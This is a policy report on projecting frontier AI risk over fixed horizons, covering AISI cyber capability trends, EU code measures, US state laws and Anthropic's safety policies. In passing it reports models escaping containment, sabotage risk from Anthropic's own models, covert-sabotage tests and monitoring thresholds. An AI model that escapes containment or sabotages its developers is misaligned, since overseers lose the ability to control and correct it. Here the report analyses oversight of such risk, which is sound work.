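# Projecting AI risks over a fixed horizon under adverse scenarios in developer reporting

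## What does it mean to project AI risk over a fixed horizon?

Projecting AI risk over a fixed horizon means estimating what harm a developer's AI models could cause, or help people cause, during a set period such as the next six or twelve months. Some laws and company policies call for these projections as well as descriptions of what the models can do on the day of release. The period a report must cover is its reporting horizon. A developer can make the projection under the conditions it expects, then repeat it under worse ones, such as faster progress than planned or a failed safeguard.

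The rules apply to only a few companies, usually called frontier developers, and identify them mainly by the amount of computation used to train a model. SB 53, a California law of 2025, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and calls those with annual revenue above $500 million "large" frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Later rounds of training count towards the total, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Even so, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with that act, was drafted on the assumption that its obligations would reach only about 5 to 15 companies.

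### What a test measures, and why the result ages

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs one for hacking skills. Each task gives the model a self-contained target system with a weakness to find and exploit. AISI attaches to each task the time that a human expert would need, which it measured for over a third of the tasks and took from expert estimates for the rest. It then works out how long a task can get before the model's success rate drops below 80%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the answer was 16 minutes, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026. That figure holds for a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, tokens being the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. (Evaluators call such a figure a "time horizon", which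 has nothing to do with a reporting horizon.)

The sixteen-minute figure describes skill, whereas risk is how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts AI with aviation, where the US standard for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers have no comparable standard. Most of them use capability as a stand-in for risk and set risk tiers, which are levels of capability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. Anthropic calls these "capability thresholds" and Google calls them "critical capability levels", according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association.

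A test score also goes out of date because people keep improving a model after the test, by training it further, connecting it to new tools, or writing better software around it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed such improvements and estimated how much training computation would have produced the same gains. Matching most of them would have taken more than five times the original amount, and matching some would have taken more than twenty times, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that policy may have to anticipate these gains.

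The 2023 review is old for this field and ran no experiments of its own, but newer tests point to the same conclusion. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported the effect of letting models work for longer. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task moved the 80% figure from roughly 2 hours to 14, without any retraining. Tokens also get cheaper, so a budget that only a government laboratory would pay for this year may later be one a criminal can afford. Sometimes the model itself also changes while keeping the same name. AISI received a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that, in 3 of 10 attempts, completed a simulated attack no model had completed before.

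Better testing is part of the remedy. Elicitation means trying to draw out everything a model can do during testing, by giving it good tools, good prompts, extra training and plenty of computation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires signatories to match the means that likely misusers would have. Thorough elicitation narrows the gap between a model's test score and what users later get out of the model, but it cannot cover tools that do not exist yet. Some faults, such as an agent's reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Tests also cannot cover the developer's next model, which may well arrive within the reporting horizon.

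### Measurement, forecast, projection, trigger

Reports on AI risk often conflate four kinds of statement. Here is an example of each, all about the same cyber capability. The measurement comes from AISI, and the other three examples are invented.

- Measurement: "With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes."
- Forecast: "There is a 60% chance that within six months we will have a model that does the same for 30-minute tasks."
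- Projection: "If the length of task doubles every eight months, our best model will manage 27-minute tasks in six months."
- Trigger: "When any model of ours passes 30 minutes on this test, we will limit it to vetted users until stronger safeguards are in place."

A projection calculates what follows if stated assumptions hold, whether or not they are likely, while a forecast states how likely something is by a given date. Climate science makes the same distinction. NCCS's *Projection*, a Swiss government glossary entry, gives the definition used by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, in which a projection depends on assumptions that may or may not come true. IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* adds that a projection becomes a forecast once someone calls it the most likely outcome. By that rule, a developer that labels one of its scenarios "expected" has made a forecast,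 even if it did not mean to.

Once the date arrives, a forecast is easier to test than a projection. About 60% of the events that a forecaster gives a 60% chance should happen, and anyone can check whether they do. But suppose the developer projected a figure of 27 minutes after six months, and the actual figure is 39. The developer can reply that its arithmetic was right and that progress was faster than assumed. That reply is fair, but it means that a projection on its own commits its author to very little. Readers also need to know how likely the author thinks the assumptions are.

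AISI fits a curve to the past results of the best models and warns that the curve is not a prediction. Anyone who extends the curve by a year and presents the result as what will happen is making a forecast that AISI did not make, without giving its probability.

A trigger is a commitment to act on an observation, so it involves no claim about the future. The Frontier Model Forum sees this as a trigger's strength, because a developer doesn't have to guess when a capability will arrive and so avoids building safeguards too early or too late. But a trigger depends on testing often enough to notice the capability, and on the safeguard's lead time, which is how long it takes to build and put in place. If a safeguard takes six months to build and the model passes the tier in four, the developer must either hold the model back for two months or run it without the safeguard. Projecting when the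 model will pass the tier helps the developer start building in time. Triggers and projections are therefore complements, and a policy made up only of triggers has a gap wherever lead times are long.

### How far ahead, and how bad

Anyone who asks for a projection has to decide how long a period it should cover and how harsh the assumed conditions should be. The baseline scenario is the set of assumptions the developer thinks most likely, and an adverse scenario is a worse but still plausible set.

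A small calculation shows how much the result depends on both. It starts from the 16 minutes above and uses a hypothetical developer risk tier of 30 minutes. AISI estimated the doubling time of the cyber figure at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. The slower pace is the baseline here, and the faster one is the adverse scenario. After *t* months, with a doubling time of *d* months, the figure is 16 × 2^(*t*/*d*) minutes.

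| Scenario | After 6 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline (doubling every 8 months) | 27 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Adverse (doubling every 4.7 months) | 39 minutes | 94 minutes |

Only the six-month baseline projection stays under the tier. Extending the period to a year or assuming the faster pace puts the model over it. In the baseline, the model crosses 30 minutes after about 7.3 months, so a six-month report would miss the crossing by little more than a month. A developer free to choose both the period and the conditions could publish an accurate report that included only the reassuring projection of the four.

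A longer horizon gives more warning time but a vaguer answer. The further ahead a projection reaches, the more its result reflects the assumed pace and the less it reflects measurements. The two scenarios differ by 12 minutes at six months and by 49 minutes at twelve. The sensible length depends partly on lead times, because a warning comes too late if the projection covers less time than the slowest safeguard takes to build.

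Severity is harder to get right because what counts as adverse keeps changing. A doubling time of 4.7 months would have been a reasonable adverse scenario in November 2025, but by February it was AISI's central estimate. By May two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new trend. The pace of development inside a company can also change. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

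Assumptions other than pace can also go wrong. An adverse scenario might include attackers who can use 50 million tokens per task when the test allowed 2.5 million, or users who have found a way around the model's refusals. The EU code deals with some of this through a safety margin, a gap between measured capability and a risk tier that allows for error and further progress. A margin is simpler than a scenario, but it doesn't specify which bad development it is meant to cover. A scenario in which everything fails at once will breach every tier, so a developer learns little from it about which safeguard to build first.

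### Two meanings of "stress test"

A stress test recalculates a projection under an adverse scenario to see whether the risk stays acceptable. People in AI also use the term for attacking a model, by writing hostile prompts or retraining it to remove its refusals, to see whether it will help with something dangerous. That practice has clearer names, red-teaming and adversarial testing, and the European Commission lists it under those names among the methods for evaluating a model.

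Red-teaming tests an existing model and produces a measurement, while a stress test in the sense used by banks tests a calculation about the future and doesn't require running the model. A company could do months of excellent red-teaming and still not know whether its risks would be acceptable next summer if progress sped up. A stress test, in turn, may include many severe scenarios but assume the effectiveness of a safeguard that a competent attacker would break in an afternoon. Red-teaming results are good inputs for a stress test, because the time testers needed to get past a safeguard is evidence about how long it might hold in an adverse scenario.

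Calculated projections have some precedent outside finance. Ziosi and colleagues describe Robust Decision Making, a method from climate and disaster planning in which planners test each option against many plausible futures and compare the results on several measures of success. Ziosi and colleagues judge that the suitability of this and similar decision methods for frontier AI is largely untested.

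### Where the idea comes from

Frontier AI safety policies date from late 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and METR published a primer on such policies. More than a dozen other leading firms followed after signing the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises made at a 2024 summit. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these policies differ from ordinary risk management because they must prepare for capabilities that have not yet emerged, and their designers drew on practice in nuclear energy, finance and national security. Much of what the designers borrowed was the idea of tiers and triggers. Quantitative methods were harder to transfer. The Forum describes AI risk estimates as mostly qualitative, and says the quantitative ones often rest on expert opinion because AI lacks the failure records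 available to nuclear engineers.

Insurers and banks have made numerical projections of this kind for years. EU rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years. Bank supervisors specify a period and a severe recession scenario, then publish how each large bank's capital would hold up. Combining a fixed period, a prescribed adverse scenario and a published result is therefore standard in banking. It is less clear how much of this AI rules include, and the first step in answering that is to establish what laws and codes oblige developers to anticipate.

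## What do laws and codes require developers to look ahead at?

The main rules on future AI risk are the EU's AI Act, with its voluntary code of practice, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Only the EU code sets fixed periods for looking ahead: six months for a company's development plans and twelve months for the adequacy of its safety policy. It doesn't specify an adverse scenario for either period. Several other duties in the code have no fixed period, though some of them concern future risk more directly than the two that do. The state laws require regular reports, but these can be entirely about the present.

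### How the EU code works

Independent experts wrote the code, which came out in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act, and the Commission also draws on the code when it judges the measures they take instead, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

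In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the forward-looking duties are in the safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The chapter covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. Every signatory must consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model.

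Each company writes two kinds of document. The Framework is its general policy, where it sets its risk tiers and describes the safeguards each tier needs. In a Model Report, the company makes its case that a particular model's risks are acceptable. It sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

### Six months of plans, twelve months of adequacy

Measure 7.3(4) requires a company to describe in its Model Report how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems in that work. The company must also describe how the resulting versions and more advanced models may differ from its current ones in capabilities and propensities (such as a tendency to deceive), and what new safeguards it intends to add. A "high-level description" is enough, so a company could probably comply by writing that it will continue training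 on coding tasks and expects the model to handle longer ones. It doesn't have to give a number or a probability, or estimate how the changes would affect risk.

So the six-month outlook mostly describes what a company intends to do. That is still useful to a regulator, because the company knows things that outsiders can't infer from public trends, such as which training runs it has planned and how much of the work it will hand to AI systems.

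Measure 1.3 reaches twice as far ahead but concerns the company's procedures. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, the company must assess whether its Framework is still adequate, given how it expects to develop, release and use its models over the next 12 months. It must do this sooner if it has good reason to think the Framework is failing, for example because a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities. A company could conclude that its tests and tiers will suit next year's models without estimating how dangerous those models will be. Measure 1.4 requires the company to send the AI Office the Framework and any updates, but does not list the assessment.

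Measure 7.6 requires companies to update the Model Reports of their most capable released models at least every six months. Each update includes a new six-month outlook, so there would normally be no gap between outlooks. No update is due if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has) are unchanged, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month. The six-monthly update is also not required if the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed.

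Suppose a company files a report on 1 March, then spends the summer training a much stronger successor and leaves the released model alone. The report's six-month outlook expires on 1 September, and the next one is due with the successor's report, on the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version first. The interim version must contain the company's case for accepting the risk but can omit the six-month outlook. The company might have to revise its Framework in the meantime, but the regulator could easily have only an expired outlook in the months before a major release.

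### Estimating when the next tier will arrive

Measure 1.1(2)(c) comes closest to requiring a forecast. For each risk with tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so there should always be a next tier whose timing the company can estimate.

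The company must estimate when it will *have* such a model, which may be well before it releases one. This makes the estimate more useful than a product roadmap, because a model can cause some kinds of harm while only staff are using it.

Companies can meet the duty with forecasts that differ a lot in value. One might write that it expects to pass its next cyber tier between mid-2027 and the end of 2028. Another might give a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by December 2027 and 90% by the end of 2028. If both pass the tier in March 2027, readers can see that the second company thought this less than 10% likely and count that against its forecasting. The first company was also wrong, but it gave no probability for its range, so readers can't tell how unlikely it thought an earlier date was.

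The estimate also covers only capability. A company has to say when it expects to pass the tier, and under Measure 1.1(2)(b) it has to describe the safeguards it would then need, but neither measure covers how long those safeguards take to build. A Framework could therefore contain an estimate of eight months to the next tier and a safeguard that takes a year to build, without showing the conflict. Adding one line on lead times would make it visible.

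Samwald and colleagues require companies to use their best efforts to collect information for these estimates while monitoring released models. They list forecasts of general trends in algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy use only as an example of the methods a company may use to study a risk, so a company can leave them out. They also set no schedule for revising the estimates beyond the yearly assessment and a general duty to keep the Framework up to date. AISI sharply shortened its estimated doubling time within three months, so a date that a company revises once a year could be badly wrong for most of that year.

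### Margins, conditions and the word "soon"

Several other duties oblige companies to allow for the future without fixing a period.

Measure 4.1 requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, though the code does not specify its size. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that fail or that users get around. Accounting for possible errors includes considering the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company that has underestimated its models before should leave a wider margin.

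AISI's cyber figures show how much room that leaves. If a company wants its model to stay under the hypothetical 30-minute tier for six months, and capability doubles every 8 months, the model can measure up to about 18 minutes today. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, the limit is about 12 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 16 minutes, is under only the first limit. Both limits leave a margin for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", and a company could defend either margin as appropriate.

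Measure 7.2(2) requires a company to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. For a cyber risk, the company might write that its case fails if attackers can afford twenty times more tokens per task, or if someone publishes a reliable way past the model's refusals. This is the nearest thing in the code to a reverse stress test, which starts from an unacceptable outcome and works back to the assumptions that would produce it. However, the company can describe the conditions in words and doesn't have to say how likely each one is.

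Under Measure 7.6, the occurrence of a listed condition is grounds for updating the report, so a company that writes a full and honest list creates more work for itself than one that writes a short, vague list. The AI Office could counter this by comparing the lists of companies with similar models and asking about conditions that only one of them lists.

Measure 4.2 is probably the duty that most directly affects what a company may do. Companies can proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. If it is reasonably foreseeable that the risks will "soon" stop being acceptable, they must first take measures to keep them acceptable, such as restricting access or adding safeguards. The code does not define "soon". In the baseline scenario above, the model crosses the 30-minute tier after about 7.3 months, so the company has to act now if "soon" means nine months, but not if it means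 six.

Two of the code's opening recitals are in tension. One applies the precautionary principle and has companies take account of current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. In the other, companies and the AI Office recognise that information about future developments may change. This second recital makes it easier for companies to be candid, because they need not fear that the AI Office will treat a plan as a promise. It also makes it harder to hold a company accountable for an outlook that was careless from the start.

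### Scenarios that companies write for themselves

Under Measures 2.2 and 3.3, companies must develop risk scenarios and use them to model each risk. Samwald and colleagues define a systemic risk scenario as one in which the risk "might materialise", in other words a route to harm. For example, a criminal group might use a model to find a flaw in hospital software and then shut down several hospitals. An adverse scenario, by contrast, sets the conditions, such as the pace of progress.

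The code lets the company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as both are "appropriate", whereas bank supervisors write the scenario themselves. Ten detailed accounts of attacks on hospitals would not amount to a stress test if every one assumed that the model and its safeguards stay exactly as they are today.

Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of how probable and how severe the harm is. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* treats this as a major advance on the usual reliance on capability thresholds. It is an advance, but the measure permits purely verbal estimates such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". It also doesn't specify the period the probability should cover. A 1% chance of a harmful event each month adds up to about 11% over a year, if the months are independent. A company that reports "1%" without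 a period could therefore mean an annual risk of 1% or of about 11%.

Stating the period each estimate covers would take companies almost no effort. Without it, nobody can compare two companies' estimates or check a series of them against what happened.

### The plan to pool forecasts

The code lets companies base their tier estimates partly on forecasts and surveys that they produce together. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, is the obvious place to organise this. In March 2026 the Taskforce discussed a plan to collect forecasts from companies twice a year and pool them anonymously, with the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, taking part. The companies asked how often forecasts would be due and how taking part would affect their compliance.

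Companies may be more willing to give honest estimates of when they will pass a dangerous tier if competitors can't trace them, because those estimates reveal a good deal about their research. But pooling the estimates loses information that regulators need. If four companies expect to pass a tier in 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, their average is 15 months, but the earliest date, at 6 months, probably matters most for public safety. A pooled forecast would need to include the spread of answers and, preferably, answers to a separate question about when the first company will pass the tier.

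Each company also defines its own tiers, which makes their forecasts hard to combine. If one company's next cyber tier means finding flaws in small websites and another's means breaking into a power grid, the average of their dates doesn't give a date for either capability. A pooled forecast works better if every company answers the same question, such as when any model will succeed at 80% of AISI's tasks of a given length. Each company would still have to work out what that forecast for the whole field implies for its own tiers.

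The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with other parts of the code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office presented ways to use data on how people use a model after its release. Such data could also improve the tier estimates. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which companies include in their Frameworks for cases where a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system and they consider advancing their own models in response. The AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A company with such a clause may drop a safeguard for reasons unrelated to its own models, and a projection that assumes it will keep all its safeguards would miss this possibility.

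The AI Office published its report of the July meeting on 3 August, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Neither CADE's account nor the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) contains a decision on pooled forecasts. The Commission's report, dated 28 October, covers how to interpret a different commitment, about who within a company is responsible for managing risk. The companies' questions from March appear to remain open.

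### What the regulator can check

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It argues that this access doesn't solve the deeper problem that companies largely decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. Whether to use an adverse scenario, and which one, is arguably also such a decision.

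GovAI finds a similar problem in tests for biological risk, where companies' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that the results are hard to compare. Outlooks on future models are likely to be harder still to compare, because they lack even a shared test. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

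The AI Office's best-known enforcement work so far concerns past events. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model escaped containment and what they have since changed in their risk assessment and safety practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The answers could also help it check companies' outlooks. If a company's last Model Report didn't list an escape among the conditions that would undermine its safety case, the AI Office has a concrete reason to doubt the rest of the list.

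The public will see less, because under Measure 10.2 companies publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive material. A published Model Report summary has to include high-level results of the risk assessment and a description of the safeguards. The measure doesn't specifically require companies to publish the six-month outlook or the tier estimates, and a company might call both commercially sensitive.

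### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to the large developers described earlier. Its central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers future harm but sets no time horizon over which that harm must be foreseeable.

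Large developers in California have three main reporting duties. They must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk and update it every year, according to ZwillGen (2025). Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a transparency report that includes the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

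California's internal-use duty covers models that the EU code can miss. Under the code, a company must prepare a Model Report before it puts a model on the market, so a model that only staff use may never have one. In California, that model could appear in a summary within three months. But the California duty covers "any assessment" the company has made, and it doesn't specify how far ahead the assessment must look. The EU code does have a reporting horizon, but mostly applies it to models intended for public release. So neither requires a company to report every few months on the risks it expects from internal models in the coming months. For anyone worried about AI systems that speed up AI research inside companies, this is probably the most serious omission in either set of rules.

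California also exempts the internal-use summaries from its public records law, according to the bill-tracking site Plural Policy, so outsiders can't check later whether a company foresaw a problem.

The enacted law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, or about how the developer manages that risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) listed a ban on false statements in the August 2025 draft of the bill too. Civil penalties reach $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a bill-tracking site. Because of the good-faith exception, a company that honestly predicts slow progress and turns out to be wrong has probably not broken the law. But a company may well have broken it if it publishes a reassuring forecast while its own staff expect something much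 worse. The state would need the company's internal estimates to prove this, which is a good argument for requiring companies to write them down.

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and later amended it. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The amended act shares its core template with the California law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That template sets no fixed period for looking ahead.

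Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to publish a framework that addresses risks from internal use and to update it annually, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Developers must also send regular summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's emergency management agency, as the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

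Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as an audit of compliance, which limits its value for projections. If a company's own framework promises an adverse scenario every six months, for example, an auditor can check that the company ran it, but without such a promise there is nothing to audit. The law could therefore make voluntary commitments to forecast more credible, but it doesn't create any, and it may make companies slower to volunteer them.

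A federal law could change these requirements, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says one is unlikely in the near term and describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard.

### The instruments side by side

In the table, only two measures of the EU code specify a period. No regulator prescribes an adverse scenario, and no instrument requires companies to choose one and recalculate their risks under it. The EU entries under "Public?" refer to the summaries that companies publish where necessary.

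| Instrument | Period ahead | What developers must project | Prescribed adverse scenario | Public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code, 7.3(4) | 6 months | Development plans, likely changes in models, new safeguards | None | Not specifically required |
| EU code, 1.3 | 12 months | Expected development, release and use, to judge the Framework | None | Not specifically required |
| EU code, 1.1(2)(c) | None | Date of passing the next risk tier | None | Not specifically required |
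| EU code, 7.2(2) | None | Conditions that would undo the case for accepting the risk | None; company lists the conditions | Not specifically required |
| EU code, 2.2 and 3.3 | None | Routes from the model to harm | None; company writes the risk scenarios | High-level results |
| EU code, 4.1 | None | Allowance for later capability gains and for errors | None; company sets the margin | Not specifically required |
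| California SB 53, framework and transparency reports | None | Foreseeable catastrophic risk | None | Yes |
| California SB 53, internal-use summaries | None (due every 3 months) | None beyond the company's own assessments | None | No |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Catastrophic risk, under the company's own framework | None | Framework is public |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | None | Framework is public; internal-use summaries go to the state |

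## What do developers' own policies and reports say about the future?

Because no regulator prescribes a scenario, a company's own policy largely determines what it projects and how far ahead. Anthropic's attempts are the best documented. In 2023 it adopted a numerical allowance for future progress, but a year later it concluded that it couldn't calculate the allowance reliably and dropped it. Since February 2026 it has published regular Risk Reports, which rate risk in words. The first report has a detailed list of events that would invalidate part of its assessment, but no estimate of how likely any of them was to happen before the next report.

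### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms, so a fourfold increase means the new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training computation. The tests also had to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would stay under the next risk tier even if its effective compute grew sixfold, which is 1.5 times the increase that triggered a new test.

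A buffer measured in compute lasts fewer months when growth is faster. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth a year as an illustration, and at that pace a sixfold buffer would last 9.8 months. If progress were twice as fast, which the footnote equates with 81-fold growth a year, the buffer would last 4.9 months. A company that tests after every fourfold increase, rather than every six months, will test sooner when progress speeds up. It is hard to know whether sixfold growth would take a model over the tier, because that requires a reliable relationship between compute and the dangerous capability.

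Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer. The admission appears in a review of the policy's first year, which Anthropic (2026) includes in its online history of the policy. The company's techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

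Version 2 of the policy, adopted the same month, dropped the buffer and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. The latest tests had finished three days late, and Anthropic said the short interval pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over improving the tests. That reason is fair, but the interval mattered most for gains from fine-tuning and better tools, which Anthropic couldn't measure precisely and so tracked by calendar time. Doubling the interval gave those gains twice as long to build up between tests. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, a single such improvement could be worth more than the fourfold step that triggered a new test.

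### Informal forecasts between tests

Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the buffer with a forecasting requirement. Version 2.2 (2025) required staff to estimate how likely further training and elicitation were to improve test results before the next comprehensive round of testing. A footnote narrowed this to informal estimates of how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would do on the same tasks when the next round began. Anthropic called these open research questions and hoped to improve the forecasts enough to rely on them when judging risk.

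This duty called for forecasts of test scores over a period that would rarely exceed about six months. Anyone with access to the forecasts could check them as soon as the next results came in. However, the policy didn't require the forecasts to be numerical, and test scores are only indirectly related to harm.

The burden of proof probably mattered more. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a risk tier, or else act as if it already had. This happened with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when the company was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for stronger safeguards. Under such a rule, a company can take precautions without first making an accurate forecast.

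The rule required Anthropic to show only that a model would stay under the tier "absent surprising advances" in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. An adverse scenario would include such advances, so the policy mostly covered the baseline scenario.

### Plans in place of forecasts

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3 introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for improving safeguards. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, lists what a Risk Report must contain. Under "Looking forward", Anthropic promises to "outline our plans for continuing to monitor and mitigate the relevant risks over time". It could keep that promise by writing that it will go on testing, without estimating what its next models will be able to do or how high the risk will be when the next report is due.

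The requirements for looking back have a similar gap. Each report must discuss changes in safeguards, models the company has started using internally since the last report, and missed Roadmap goals. It doesn't have to compare the capabilities the company expected its models to have with those they turned out to have. Without that comparison, the reports don't build a track record of how accurate the company's expectations were, and the EU code expects companies to consider the accuracy of past assessments when they set a safety margin.

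Version 3.4 also allows a report to describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication, partly because Anthropic wants reports to stay applicable "over several months". That is in effect a claim about the future, because a report stays applicable only if nothing important changes. With reports six months apart, readers can be relying on a description that is seven months old.

Anthropic must make a forecast to apply its tier for automated research. It will consider the tier crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, to find it plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and to consider the trend likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

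In July, Anthropic clarified that the tier is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research while other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace constant. This fits the tier's purpose of catching self-reinforcing acceleration, but the pace holds only if the slowdown lasts. If a chip shortage is holding progress back and new data centres end it, the company could go from well below the tier to above it with little change in what its models can do. The end of such a shortage is therefore an obvious adverse scenario to calculate.

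### What would invalidate the February report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible". It gave the risk from known chemical and biological weapons the same rating as sabotage, and rated the risk from novel ones "low", with substantial uncertainty. The company had said that reports under its new policy would "quantify risk", but none of these ratings includes a number or a time period.

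The best forward-looking passage is a table in the section on sabotage. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic (2025) had already set out conditions under which a future model would be covered. The February table goes further and pairs each claim that the assessment depends on with events that would cast doubt on it. Here are four of the more precise ones, in simplified form. (The alignment audit is Anthropic's check for dangerous goals, and SHADE-Arena is one of its tests of covert sabotage.)

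| Claim the assessment depends on | Event that would cast doubt on it |
| --- | --- |
| New capabilities have not made the alignment audit unreliable | A new model reasons better by at least as much as the best models improved in three months of early 2025 |
| Progress is gradual | A new model gets at least five times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, or a gain in pretraining worth five times the compute |
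| Safeguards outside the model still work | A new model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena |
| Many forms of monitoring show what the model is doing | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see how a new model behaves in a high-risk setting |

This is close to the list of conditions that the EU code requires, and it would be a good start for a reverse stress test. The numbers make it harder for the company to explain away a breach. But Anthropic doesn't say how likely the conditions are. It presumably knew in February which training runs it had planned, so it could have said whether it expected a fivefold increase in reinforcement learning by the summer.

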